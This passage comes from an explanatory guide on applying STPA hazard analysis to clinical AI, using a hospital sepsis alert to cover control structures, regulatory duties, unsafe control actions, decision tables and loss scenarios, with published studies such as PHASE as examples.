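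The EU AI Act imposes duties on the hospital as well as the vendor. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

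These duties will be legally binding, but they do not apply yet. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A sepsis alert would probably fall under the later date, which applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. An EU hospital drawing its structure in late 2026 could show these duties as dashed arrows labelled with the start date.

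### Whether an AI recommendation is a command

The sepsis alert is feedback about the patient, not a control action on the nurse, even though it prompts her to act. Leveson and Thomas likewise treat a high temperature reading as feedback, even though it may cause a controller to turn on a fan. They associate control with purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, with supervision and with authority. The software has no authority over the nurse, does not supervise her work and cannot examine the patient as she can. The table therefore has no row for the software.

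The STPA team should leave the sepsis alarm's arrow as feedback, even though FDA's description of the alarm as a "specific diagnostic output or directive" seems to suggest otherwise. FDA is deciding whether the software is a device, while the team is deciding whose choices to examine. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for manufacturers, agency staff explain that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. A busy nurse might therefore treat an alert as an order, although nobody gave the software that authority. The team should record this as a possible cause of an unsafe decision.

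Different arrangements lead to different diagrams. Suppose the committee rules that nurses must call a doctor within 15 minutes of every alert. The command then comes from the committee, and the alert only signals when it applies. If the rule is bad, the diagram shows who can change it. If the software orders a blood test by itself whenever a score passes the threshold, it is directing part of the patient's care, so it needs its own row, with the patient data it stores as its process model.

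Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that confusing control actions with feedback rarely has much effect on the results. A team that draws the alert as a control action will ask in the third step of STPA what happens if the software doesn't send it, while a team that draws it as feedback will ask in the fourth step what happens if it is missing or late. Either way, the team should discover that a septic patient might never trigger an alert. This seems right as long as the team completes both steps, but a team that draws the alert as feedback and runs out of time after the third step could miss the problem.

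### An auditor who can report but not order

Suppose the hospital has an internal auditor who examines the alert and the committee's work once a year. She reads the minutes, reviews a sample of cases and writes a report, but she can't suspend the alert or tell the committee to do so. She therefore controls neither. On the diagram, she belongs on the feedback path from the committee to the board, because her report helps the board judge whether the committee has the alert under control.

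If the auditor reports only to the committee, the people whose decisions she has criticised choose what to do about her criticism. In the example, she reports to the board, which can direct the committee. By contrast, nobody had a defined duty to respond to the outside researchers who exposed the failures of the first Epic Sepsis Model.

Some auditors can demand records or require a written reply within 30 days. These powers are control actions on the committee, so the team should draw them as downward arrows. They give the auditor control over information but not over the alert. An accreditor also inspects and reports, but it is a controller of the hospital because it can withhold accreditation.

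The diagram can make an auditor look more independent than she is, because the same person may appear in two boxes. Joyce and colleagues recommend that, if possible, the team overseeing a deployment share no members with the deployment team. Writing people's names beside the boxes shows whether anyone is reporting on their own work.

### Software that device law does not reach

The hospital in the example also uses an AI tool that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Joyce and colleagues observe that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside FDA's authority, and some fall outside federal regulation altogether. Such a tool can still contribute to a hazard. If a draft note leaves out yesterday's fever and nobody corrects it, the next doctor may not suspect an infection, and sepsis could go untreated.

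FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software that meets the definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports critics' argument that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute. In January 2026, FDA said it would not enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

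This puts similar tools under different oversight. FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, or for one that predicts future cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. But FDA will oversee the cardiovascular tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the decision is urgent. An antibiotic tool designed for suspected sepsis might lose its exemption for the same reason.

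The team draws the note-drafting tool without a regulator above its vendor. For the antibiotic tool it draws a dashed arrow, because FDA keeps the legal power but doesn't plan to use it. In both cases the team goes through the regulator's responsibilities and asks who will take over each one. The committee might test the tool before the hospital buys it, since no regulator has reviewed the vendor's claims. The hospital's contract might also require the vendor to give notice of updates and report known faults. A contract gives the hospital less control over the vendor than a regulator would have, because the hospital can stop using the tool but can't stop the vendor from selling it to others.

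None of this will happen if the committee doesn't know the tool exists. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools that records each tool's purpose, intended users and who is accountable for it. The inventory should list functions separately where necessary, because FDA notes that one product can contain both device and non-device functions. For example, an electronic record system might include both the sepsis alert and the note-drafting tool. If the team drew that system as one box, the regulator would appear to oversee both.

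### A vendor and a hospital that change the same model

The vendor can update the sepsis model, and the committee can change the score at which an alert appears. Leveson and Thomas describe this arrangement as two controllers acting in parallel on a shared process. The arrangement lets each controller act quickly, but each may make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing, and it can become unclear who is responsible.

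Suppose the alert appears at a score of 20, and both the vendor and the committee want fewer false alarms. The vendor releases a new version that gives most patients lower scores. In the same week, the committee uses last month's data to raise the threshold to 25. A patient with early sepsis would have scored 27 on the old version but scores 23 on the new one. Either change alone would still have triggered the alert, because 23 is above the old threshold and 27 is above the new one. With both changes, no alert appears, even though each was reasonable given what its makers knew.

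A predetermined change control plan helps only with the vendor's side of this. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, FDA wants manufacturers to specify whether they will make changes automatically or manually, and whether the changes will be the same everywhere or depend on the characteristics of a site. One of FDA's examples is an intensive care alarm whose manufacturer retrains the model to reduce false alarms. FDA also recommends stating in the labelling that updates may alter a device's performance. But these are recommendations, and the committee cannot learn from a general warning how a particular update will affect its own patients' scores. The vendor also cannot learn from the plan which threshold each hospital has chosen.

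To deal with this, the hospital and the vendor could keep their separate powers but agree to notify each other before making a change, which the team would draw as a horizontal arrow between them. This takes little effort, but it depends on both sides reading the notices. Alternatively, they could route every update through the committee, which would test it on recent local patients before accepting it. Authority would then be clear, but the committee might take weeks to approve an urgent correction. Leveson and Thomas describe the same trade-off for linear hierarchies, which make coordination easier but can slow the response.

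The team in the example combines the two. No update goes live until the committee has tested it with the current threshold and accepted it, and the committee tells the vendor whenever it changes the threshold. But either side can switch off a faulty version immediately. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case, in which several operators can each abort an operation without going through a chain of command.

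Switching off a sepsis alert can be unsafe, however, because nurses who are used to it may be slower to recognise sepsis without it and may assume that no alert means their patients are well. The vendor must therefore tell the wards and the committee as soon as it switches off a version, so that nurses can start screening patients by hand.

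## Unsafe control actions

In the third step of STPA, the team works out when each control action on the diagram would be dangerous. For example, suspending the sepsis alert protects patients if the alert has started to miss too many cases and nurses can screen for sepsis by hand, but endangers them if the alert works well and nurses have nothing to replace it with.

Leveson and Thomas define an *unsafe control action* (UCA) as a control action that "will lead to a hazard" in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context is essential because designers would never include an action that was unsafe in every context. "Unsafe" refers only to the hazards identified in the first step of the analysis, so a decision can be expensive, unpopular or against hospital policy without being a UCA.

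As with hazards, STPA assumes the worst case, so a nurse's failure to call the doctor about a septic patient is a UCA even if another doctor notices the patient on a routine round. For the same reason, the team can't drop a UCA just because a safeguard exists. The safeguard might fail, and nobody would want the unsafe decision even if it worked.

### Four types and four parts

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The committee's power to suspend the alert on a ward illustrates all of them. (The alert's *sensitivity* is the share of septic patients it catches.)

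- **Not provided.** UCA-1: The committee does not suspend the alert on a ward when its sensitivity there is below the agreed limit. [H-1, H-4]
- **Provided.** UCA-2: The committee suspends the alert on a ward when manual screening is not ready there. [H-1]
- **Too early, too late or out of order.** UCA-3: The committee suspends the alert on a ward before telling the nurses there to start manual screening. [H-1]
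- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** UCA-4: The committee ends a suspension before it has tested the corrected version on the ward's recent patients. [H-1, H-4]

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, such as a suspension. A nurse's call to the doctor has no duration in any useful sense, so the team would mark that type "not applicable" for the call. The team could also treat "suspend" and "reinstate" as two separate commands. UCA-4 would then be a case of reinstating the alert too early, and the analysis would cover the same problem.

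Some actions involve an amount or a direction. When the committee retunes the alert, it can move the threshold too far, not far enough or in the wrong direction. All three are cases of the second type.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". It is hard to think of a fifth, since an action that leads to a hazard is either missing or present, and if it is present, its content, timing or duration must be wrong. But the completeness covers only the types, so a team can consider all four and still miss a UCA because nobody thought of the right context.

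A written UCA has four parts: the source, the type, the control action and the context. In UCA-1, the source is the committee, the type is "does not", the control action is suspending the alert on a ward, and the context is that the alert's sensitivity there is below the limit. The linked hazards follow in brackets, and Leveson and Thomas sometimes count the link to hazards as a fifth part.

Linking each UCA to a hazard can expose gaps in the first step. Suppose a nurse on the team proposes another UCA: the committee orders manual screening when a ward is short of staff. This seems dangerous, but it doesn't match any hazard, because H-3 covers only the time staff spend responding to alerts. The team therefore widens H-3 to cover all the work of finding septic patients, whether by alert or by hand.

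### Contexts as combinations of values

With the four types, a team knows what to ask about a control action, but not which contexts to consider. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, described the existing search for UCAs as ad hoc and proposed a systematic procedure that breaks each context into variables and their values. In one of his examples, an automatic train door opens while the train is moving. The variable is the train's motion, and its value is "moving". Writing the context this way prompts the analyst to consider the other value, "stopped", and then other variables, such as whether the train is at a platform.

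Formally, Thomas writes a UCA as a tuple (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller, such as the train door controller.
- T is the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action, such as the command to open the doors.
- Co is the context, a set of conditions that each give one variable one value. No variable appears twice.

A tuple counts as a UCA only if it can cause one of the listed hazards. Software can generate every possible tuple, but early in a design there is rarely a model good enough for software to work out the consequences, so people have to remove the harmless ones.

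T has only two values here, so the analyst considers timing separately, asking whether acting too early or too late would be hazardous in each context in which the controller acts. Thomas recommends replacing vague timing with a condition where possible. For example, "the robotic arm captures the spacecraft too early" becomes "the robotic arm captures the spacecraft while its thrusters are on", which engineers can design against. He handles duration by treating the command to stop as a separate control action. Early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". According to Thomas, it was added in 2011, after his procedure had found UCAs that earlier analyses had missed.

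The hazards help analysts choose which variables to use. In the sepsis example, the alert's performance matters because of H-4, and whether nurses have another way to find septic patients matters because of H-1.

### When to suspend the alert

The team applies this procedure to the committee's action "suspend the alert on a ward", using three yes-or-no variables:

- **Sensitivity below the limit:** the alert catches a smaller share of the ward's septic patients than the agreed limit requires.
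- **Screening ready:** the ward has trained nurses with enough time to start screening by hand at once, and trials have shown that they find at least the share of cases the limit requires.
- **Fix within a day:** the vendor has a correction that the committee can test and install within 24 hours.

Three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The committee can suspend the alert or not in each context, so the team has 16 cases to judge.

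| Context | Sensitivity below limit? | Screening ready? | Fix within a day? | Suspending | Not suspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No hazard | No hazard |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No hazard | No hazard |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | **Unsafe** (H-1) | No hazard |
| 4 | No | No | No | **Unsafe** (H-1) | No hazard |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No hazard | **Unsafe** (H-1, H-4) |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No hazard | **Unsafe** (H-1, H-4) |
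| 7 | Yes | No | Yes | **Unsafe** (H-1) | **Unsafe** (H-1, H-4) |
| 8 | Yes | No | No | **Unsafe** (H-1) | **Unsafe** (H-1, H-4) |

Suspending the alert is unsafe whenever screening isn't ready, and not suspending it is unsafe whenever sensitivity is below the limit. In contexts 1 and 2, suspending a good alert would waste the nurses' time but would not lead to any listed hazard. Thomas similarly concludes that keeping train doors closed at a platform when there is no emergency and nobody is in the doorway is not hazardous, unless the stakeholders count inconvenience to passengers as a loss.

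Whether a fix is expected soon does not change any of the verdicts. The team included this condition because committee members said they would leave a poor alert running if a fix was due the next day. But a septic patient can deteriorate badly within hours, and H-4 applies even for short periods. A quick fix means fewer patients are exposed, which could help the committee choose between two bad options. The table doesn't show this because it records whether a hazard can occur, not how likely it is or how long it lasts. The team can therefore merge the rows in pairs and write "doesn't matter" in the fix column, as Thomas does in his tables.

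The table marks suspension as safe when screening is ready and unsafe when it is not. This is consistent with the rule that the team can't dismiss a UCA because of a safeguard, since the table covers both cases rather than assuming that screening is ready. Thomas treats a valve in a nuclear power plant in the same way. If there is a leak, closing the valve is the right action when other cooling systems are adequate, and hazardous when they are not.

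### When both choices are unsafe

In contexts 7 and 8, the alert misses too many patients and the nurses can't yet replace it. Patients with sepsis may go untreated whether or not the committee suspends the alert.

Thomas's formal version detects such cases automatically. Let R be true in every context where the controller's rules require it to act, and false everywhere else. To be safe, R has to satisfy two conditions:

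1. If acting in a context leads to a hazard, R must be false in that context.
2. If not acting in a context leads to a hazard, R must be true in that context.

In contexts 7 and 8, R would have to be both true and false. The hospital therefore can't write a rule for the committee on how to suspend the alert safely, and appointing more diligent members would not help. Thomas distinguishes a conflict between safety goals, where acting causes one hazard and not acting causes another, from a fundamental design flaw, where both cause the same hazard. Here both cause H-1, and the flaw is that the hospital allowed a ward to depend on the alert without a working alternative.

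The hospital could rank the two options and accept the less harmful one. For example, the committee might leave the alert on because even a poor alert catches some patients. Thomas allows for such rankings but thinks it is usually better to change the design so that neither hazard occurs. The team therefore recommends running the alert only on wards where manual screening is ready, and having those wards rehearse the screening every three months. It also looks at the committee's other control actions, such as lowering the threshold, which might bring sensitivity back above the limit if staff have time for the extra false alarms.

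The table also reveals missing feedback. Thomas points out that a controller's process model must include at least the variables that make its actions hazardous. In the control structure the team drew earlier, the committee receives information about missed cases and false alarms but not about whether a ward is ready to screen by hand, so it could commit UCA-2 without knowing. The team therefore adds the results of the screening rehearsals to the committee's feedback.

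A table like this can miss unsafe control actions if it leaves out a relevant variable. This one has no variable for false alarms, so it classifies a sensitive alert as harmless even if the alert takes up more of the nurses' time than the ward can spare. Adding false alarms as a yes-or-no variable would double the table to 16 contexts and 32 cases, and a table with ten yes-or-no variables would have 1,024 contexts. Thomas keeps tables manageable by grouping related conditions, such as fire, smoke and toxic gas under "emergency", and by writing rules that software can apply to many rows at once. But he acknowledges that analysts still have to identify the relevant variables themselves.

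### Constraints on each controller

The team then inverts each UCA into a *controller constraint*, which specifies what a controller must or must not do. The safety constraints from the first step apply to the whole system, whereas a controller constraint assigns a duty to a specific controller. Here is one UCA for each of four other controllers in the example, with the resulting constraint.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Type | Controller constraint |
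|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse** | UCA-5: The nurse does not call the doctor when a patient has untreated sepsis. [H-1] | Not provided | The nurse must call the doctor when a patient has untreated sepsis. |
| **Doctor** | UCA-6: The doctor continues sepsis treatment after test results have ruled sepsis out. [H-2] | Applied too long | The doctor must stop sepsis treatment once test results have ruled sepsis out. |
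| **Vendor** | UCA-7: The vendor warns hospitals about a faulty version more than 24 hours after confirming the fault. [H-4] | Too late | The vendor must warn hospitals within 24 hours of confirming a fault. |
| **Regulator** | UCA-8: The regulator authorises a planned change to the alert when the vendor's test plan could not detect a fall in sensitivity. [H-4] | Provided | The regulator must not authorise a planned change unless the vendor's test plan could detect a fall in sensitivity. |

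The nurse can't follow her constraint as written, because she can't see directly whether a patient has sepsis. The constraint would be easier to follow if the team changed the context to "when a patient shows signs of sepsis", but this might leave out the man whose fast pulse after surgery looked like a sign of pain. So the team keeps the patient's true state in the UCA and treats the constraint as a requirement on the whole ward, which has to give the nurse enough information to recognise sepsis. In the fourth step of STPA, the team examines why she might not have that information.

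A vendor that takes months to confirm a fault can still meet its constraint, because the 24 hours start only at confirmation. The team could start them at the first credible report instead, but hospitals would then get more warnings about faults that turn out not to exist. Alternatively, it could add a second UCA for a vendor that does not investigate reports promptly.

The regulator's unsafe control action stays on the list even though the committee tests every update before accepting it. That test is a safeguard, but a small hospital may have too few recent sepsis cases to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity.

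### Badly worded UCAs

A common mistake is to put a state of mind in the context, as in "The nurse dismisses the alert when she believes it is a false alarm." Leveson and Thomas require the context to describe actual conditions, because a belief may be true or false. If the nurse is right, she should dismiss the alert. The correct version is "The nurse dismisses the alert when the patient has untreated sepsis." This also covers a nurse who dismisses the alert by accident or because she is busy, so the team can look for several causes rather than one.

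A second mistake is to describe an outcome instead of a context. "The committee suspends the alert, resulting in a patient's death" omits what made the suspension dangerous. Inverting it gives "The committee must not suspend the alert if this will result in a patient's death", which the committee can't apply because it can't know the outcome in advance. With UCA-2, the committee can check whether manual screening is ready before it acts. Leveson and Thomas allow a UCA to mention its result as long as it also states the context.

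A judgment of negligence also does not belong in a UCA, although a court or an employer may have good reasons to make one. People investigating an incident may be tempted to write, for example, "The committee negligently fails to suspend the alert." "Negligently" means that the committee breached a duty of care, but a careful committee with misleading figures could make the same decision and endanger the same patients. The resulting constraint, that the committee must not be negligent, does not specify what anyone should do. In contexts 7 and 8, an investigator who looked only at the harm could call the committee negligent whatever it had decided. Staff may also be less willing to help if analysts assign blame before looking at causes.

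### PHASE and a sepsis model for preterm babies

Few published studies identify UCAs for clinical AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a model that predicts sepsis in preterm babies, software that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image tools. They used the experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that adapts STPA for people who develop and manage machine learning systems.

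The sepsis model comes from a hospital in the Netherlands. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to predict late-onset sepsis, which develops after the first week of life, before clinicians suspect it. At the time of the analysis it was running in "shadow mode", meaning that clinicians did not use its output to make diagnoses. The lead author gathered information from two experts who had helped build the model and from a published article about it, and then analysed three stages separately:

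- **Data collection and processing** produced nine UCAs, such as selecting unsuitable clinical variables or putting a baby in the wrong group (sepsis or no sepsis).
- **Model development and evaluation** produced twelve, including using biased or implausible data and simulating the model's use under unrealistic assumptions.
- **Clinical use** produced another twelve, such as a physician ordering a blood culture too late or the warning system raising too many alarms.

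The number of unsafe control actions (UCAs) for clinical use depends partly on how the analysts drew the control structure. They treated the alarm as feedback in one version, where physicians may ignore the warning system, and as a control action in the other, where physicians must use it. Their twelve UCAs include alarm failures, which count as UCAs only in the second version.

These results show that analysts can apply the third step to the development of a clinical model as well as to its use, but not that the lists are complete or that acting on them would make babies safer. The lead author did most of the analysis, and experts and co-authors checked it. The model was not yet guiding care, so the researchers could not compare the UCAs with incidents in practice. UCA counts are also hard to compare between systems. Researchers found 17 UCAs in operating the insulin device and 22 in preparing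 training data for image generators, but these totals depend on how many control actions they examined and how finely they divided them.

Rismani and colleagues found that the third step needed little modification for AI. PHASE keeps the four types of UCA and makes larger changes elsewhere. It encourages analysts to consider losses such as privacy and fairness, and it lets a component be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. It also describes three common kinds of UCA in AI systems: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication or coordination. This grouping may help a team notice UCAs it has overlooked, but it sorts them mainly by cause, and analysts examine causes in the fourth step.

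PHASE's examples also show how easy it is to leave out the context that makes an action unsafe. The guideline's table has separate columns for the controller, the control action, the context and each type of UCA. One example concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The UCA is that the judge enters incorrect information, but the context, "The judge inputs the required data into the COMPAS platform", only restates the action. In another example, a filter removes outliers from a dataset. The context is a recidivism algorithm in criminal justice, which describes the setting but not the condition that makes the filter's action unsafe. A more useful version would be "The filter removes a group's records when the dataset already contains too few people from that group." A hospital using PHASE's table should write each UCA as a full sentence and check it against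 Leveson and Thomas's rules.

### The developer as controller

In the development stage of the Dutch case, the controller is the data scientist or the whole development team. The controller controls model selection, training settings, and simulations of how the model would perform over time. Physicians advise the developers but don't direct them.

The hazards in the Dutch analysis are states of the model rather than of the patient's care. One is a model that does not meet its performance requirements, and another is a model that clinicians cannot interpret. These hazards are reasonable for developers, who control the model but not the ward. However, more steps separate them from a loss, since a bad model harms a baby only if the hospital adopts it and clinicians rely on it.

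Developers also have less direct control than most controllers. They choose the data, the variables and the training settings, but they can't command the model to catch 80% of cases. Rismani and colleagues therefore draw the system boundary around the development process, not just the model. A UCA has to describe a decision the developers can make, such as which data to include.

Whether a control action comes too early or too late usually depends on the stage of the project, rather than on minutes or hours as it does on a ward. For example, some of the twelve UCAs in the Dutch case involve developers making decisions before clinicians have given their views. A bad choice by a vendor's developer can also endanger patients in every hospital that buys the product, whereas a nurse who fails to call a doctor endangers one patient.

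One hazard in the Dutch analysis was a training dataset containing information that exists only because a physician already suspected sepsis. The vendor's developers in the constructed example could create the same hazard by training the model on data that include blood culture orders. Doctors order these tests when they suspect sepsis, so the model would learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion as well as the disease. This gives another UCA: "The developers include blood culture orders in the training data when the alert is meant to find sepsis before doctors suspect it." The constraint is that the developers must leave out such information.

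The committee might not notice if the vendor broke this constraint. The alert would flag many patients who had sepsis, so its measured sensitivity could look excellent, and the committee, following its table, would keep the alert running. But many of those patients would already be getting treatment, while the alert would miss patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed. The team therefore redefines sensitivity to count only the patients whom the alert flags before a doctor suspects sepsis.

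## Loss scenarios and the causes of unsafe control

In the fourth step of STPA, the team writes *loss scenarios* to explain why someone would make each unsafe decision, or what could stop a sound one from taking effect. The hospital can see from the list of UCAs which decisions to worry about, but it needs the scenarios to know what to change.

A scenario briefly describes how several causes combine. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list causes one at a time, such as "loss of power", which leads analysts to overlook how the causes interact. On a ward, such a list might include "alarm fatigue" and "staff shortage". A scenario would connect them: "The nurse opens the alert 40 minutes late because she is covering for an absent colleague and the last five alerts were false."

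### Four classes of scenario

Analysts have usually searched for loss scenarios using a control-loop diagram annotated with prompts such as "feedback delays". In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) quotes a complaint that this search feels ad hoc compared with the search for UCAs, and proposes a more formal method. For each UCA, the team writes four broad scenarios, one for each place where the loop can go wrong.

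| Class | Information reaching the controller | Controller's decision | Controlled process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Unsafe controller behaviour** | Correct | Unsafe | Follows the unsafe decision |
| **2. Unsafe feedback path** | Wrong, late or missing | Unsafe | Follows the unsafe decision |
| **3. Unsafe control path** | Any | Safe | Receives the command late, altered or not at all |
| **4. Unsafe behaviour of the controlled process** | Any | Safe | Receives the command but does not respond as it should |

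The team looks for solutions to the broad scenarios before adding detail. It can add detail by asking people who know the system why the controller would make such a decision. Thomas reports that this took less than 15 minutes on one real project. Going through a model of the controller part by part is more rigorous. Either way, the team has to consider causes that involve no failure as well as those that do.

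Even a broad scenario can expose a missing requirement. The Mars Polar Lander crashed after a misleading touchdown signal, which is a problem with feedback. Thomas also asks why the computer would shut down the engines if its input correctly showed that the craft was in the air. It could do so because the software had no rule against shutting down the engines without an active landing indication. Thomas says this omission contributed to the crash, and that the project's safety assessment missed it because the assessment covered only failures.

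Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, lists projects in aviation, nuclear power, cars and software that tried the approach over eight years, and says that every project found overlooked scenarios. This is encouraging, but Thomas developed the approach, and the tutorial doesn't report how many scenarios each project found or whether the older search found any that the new one missed. Thomas acknowledges that the approach takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. The four classes cover the whole loop, but a team can still miss a cause within a class.

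### Four explanations for one missed treatment

The team in the constructed example applies the four classes to a new UCA:

- UCA-9: The doctor does not order treatment when the patient has sepsis and the alert is silent. [H-1]

The alert appears on the nurse's screen, so the doctor learns only indirectly that it has not fired. Either nobody calls him, or the nurse calls and mentions that there has been no alert.

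**Unsafe controller behaviour.** At 3 a.m. a nurse calls the doctor about a woman who had bowel surgery two days earlier. She correctly reports a fever, fast breathing and falling blood pressure, and adds that no alert has appeared. The doctor has treated many septic patients whom the alert flagged but has rarely heard about the ones it missed. He takes the lack of an alert as evidence against sepsis, decides the woman is dehydrated, orders fluids and plans to see her in the morning. The hospital could tell doctors what share of sepsis cases the alert misses, and could forbid withholding treatment because no alert has appeared.

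In one scenario with an unsafe feedback path, a man has early sepsis with vague symptoms. The nurse sees no reason to call the doctor, and no alert appears because the vendor's developers trained the model on data that included blood culture orders. His score will stay low until a doctor orders cultures, which the doctor won't do until something suggests sepsis. Leveson and Thomas require the team to explain why the information was inadequate, so "the alert missed the patient" would be an unfinished scenario. The remedy depends on that explanation: here the vendor has to retrain the model, but retraining wouldn't help if the cause were that the nurse had entered the man's vital signs two hours late.

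**Unsafe control path.** The doctor suspects sepsis although no alert has appeared. She orders antibiotics in the electronic record but forgets to mark the order as urgent, so it waits in the pharmacy's routine queue. The nurse has seen no alert either, so she isn't expecting a new order and finds it only at the next medication round. The hospital could make "urgent" the default for these antibiotics and notify the nurse of each order.

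**Unsafe behaviour of the controlled process.** The order arrives and the nurse starts the drip on time, but the tube has slipped out of the vein and the drug is leaking into the surrounding tissue. The record shows that the patient has had a dose, so the doctor believes treatment has begun. No alert appears, so nobody examines the patient again for hours. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aviation, in which an aircraft's brakes work but it doesn't slow down because the runway is wet. The hospital could require a nurse to check the drip and the patient soon after the first dose, even without an alert.

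The doctor made the right decision in the cases of the delayed order and the leaking drip, so UCA-9 did not strictly occur. The team records these cases anyway because the patient still went without treatment (H-1). If the hospital studied only doctors' decisions, it might respond to all four cases by training doctors, which would not help with a slow pharmacy queue or a displaced tube.

It can be hard to tell which class a scenario belongs to. The alert's silence in the woman's case was misleading information, so an analyst could blame the feedback path. Thomas allows for this by noting that other inputs may conflict with the correct one or override it. Choosing a class matters less than finding both remedies, which are an alert that misses fewer patients and doctors who don't rely on its silence.

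### How a person reaches an unsafe decision

To explain the 3 a.m. decision, the team needs to know what the doctor believed, how he came to believe it, and how his beliefs led to his choice. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) extends STPA to examine why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate at the time. It uses the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, as an example. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, builds on France's work and applies it to managers and organisations as well as operators.

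Harrington starts from Thomas's model of a controller, which has responsibilities, a process model, a way of updating it, a current state, a way of making decisions, and inputs from elsewhere. She makes three changes to represent a person:

- The process model becomes a mental model, which comes from experience and training and not from a programmer.
- The updating of beliefs becomes "information processing", because people can't pay attention to everything they see and hear.
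- The current state becomes the current goal. A machine may respond differently to the same input when it is in a different mode, and a person may do so when pursuing a different goal.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish a controller's beliefs about the controlled process, the automation, the environment and other controllers. The doctor believes that the woman is dehydrated, that the alert catches nearly every septic patient, and that the surgeons will review her at 7 a.m. Only the first belief is about her medical condition. If he had known that the alert often misses patients, or that the surgeons would not arrive until noon, he might have gone to see her.

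Thomas describes several ways a belief can end up wrong. A person may assume by default that nothing has changed, or may update the belief incorrectly, too late or for too short a time. The doctor's default came from the evening handover, when a colleague told him that the woman was recovering well. Harrington notes that people may stick to their first hypothesis if the evidence against it doesn't stand out, and that they judge how likely an event is by how often they have encountered it. The doctor's experience of the alert is a biased sample, because he hears about septic patients when the alert flags them, while the missed cases often turn up later on someone else's shift. Given what he has seen, it is reasonable for him to think that the alert rarely misses anyone.

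Harrington explains how the doctor chooses an action using Rasmussen's distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based decisions. People make rule-based decisions by matching the situation to a familiar response. When no familiar response fits, they have to make a knowledge-based decision, reasoning from their understanding of the system. Giving fluids for low blood pressure after surgery is a rule, and often a good one. It is hard to recognise when to abandon it, especially at night with other patients waiting. People also act to test a hypothesis. The doctor may give fluids partly to see whether the woman's blood pressure recovers, but if she has sepsis, it goes untreated while he waits.

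Goals and authority also affect the choice. If the hospital is campaigning against unnecessary antibiotics, the doctor may be more inclined to wait. If he is junior and needs a senior colleague's approval for a restricted antibiotic, he could correctly diagnose sepsis and still be unable to order the drug, a problem that more training in recognising sepsis would not solve.

### "Human error" as an explanation

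An incident report on the woman's case might give the cause as "human error: doctor failed to recognise sepsis". This accurately describes what happened but doesn't explain why, and it points towards retraining or disciplining the doctor. But the next doctor on nights would get the same kind of handover, know just as little about the cases the alert misses, and could easily make the same decision.

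Harrington describes a 2017 case at a Tennessee hospital. A nurse meant to give a claustrophobic patient the sedative Versed before a scan, but gave vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and the patient died. The unit was badly understaffed. The nurse was a "floater" who worked wherever the hospital needed help, and so had less experience of radiology than a specialised nurse. The nurse had years of training, and analysts had studied the hazards of the drug-dispensing cabinet, but nobody had given the same attention to the conditions in which nurses used it. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers responsible for those conditions did not face the same scrutiny.

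Harrington argues that a better hazard analysis could have prevented the death. This is plausible, but easy to say in hindsight. A fairer test would be whether analysts who had never heard of the case would have found the scenario and persuaded the hospital to act on it.

Explaining why a decision seemed reasonable does not establish that the person who made it was blameless, which remains a question for an employer or a court.

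"Automation bias" can become the same kind of label. A useful scenario would instead state what the doctor believed about the alert and why.

### A study of computer-aided diagnosis

The computer-aided diagnosis study by Hagiwara and colleagues included automation bias in its list of hazards. The study covers only the interaction between clinician and software, and its diagram shows the patient and the treatment only for context.

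Their control structure has three main parts: the clinician, the diagnostic software, and a module that explains the software's output. They analysed five control actions: the software provides a diagnosis, the clinician asks for clarification, the module explains the diagnosis, the clinician verifies it, and the clinician makes the final decision. Because the diagnosis counts as a control action in this analysis, a wrong diagnosis by the software is an unsafe control action.

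The analysis identified 12 unsafe control actions. In some, the software gives a misleading diagnosis or the module gives an unclear explanation. In others, the clinician doesn't check the output properly, relies on it without considering alternatives, or disregards it entirely.

Hagiwara and colleagues derived 22 loss scenarios from these unsafe control actions. In one, the software gives an explanation that is technically correct but doesn't fit the clinician's mental model, so the clinician misinterprets it. They grouped the causes into four areas: limits of the algorithm, limits of computing resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust. They concentrated on the last two.

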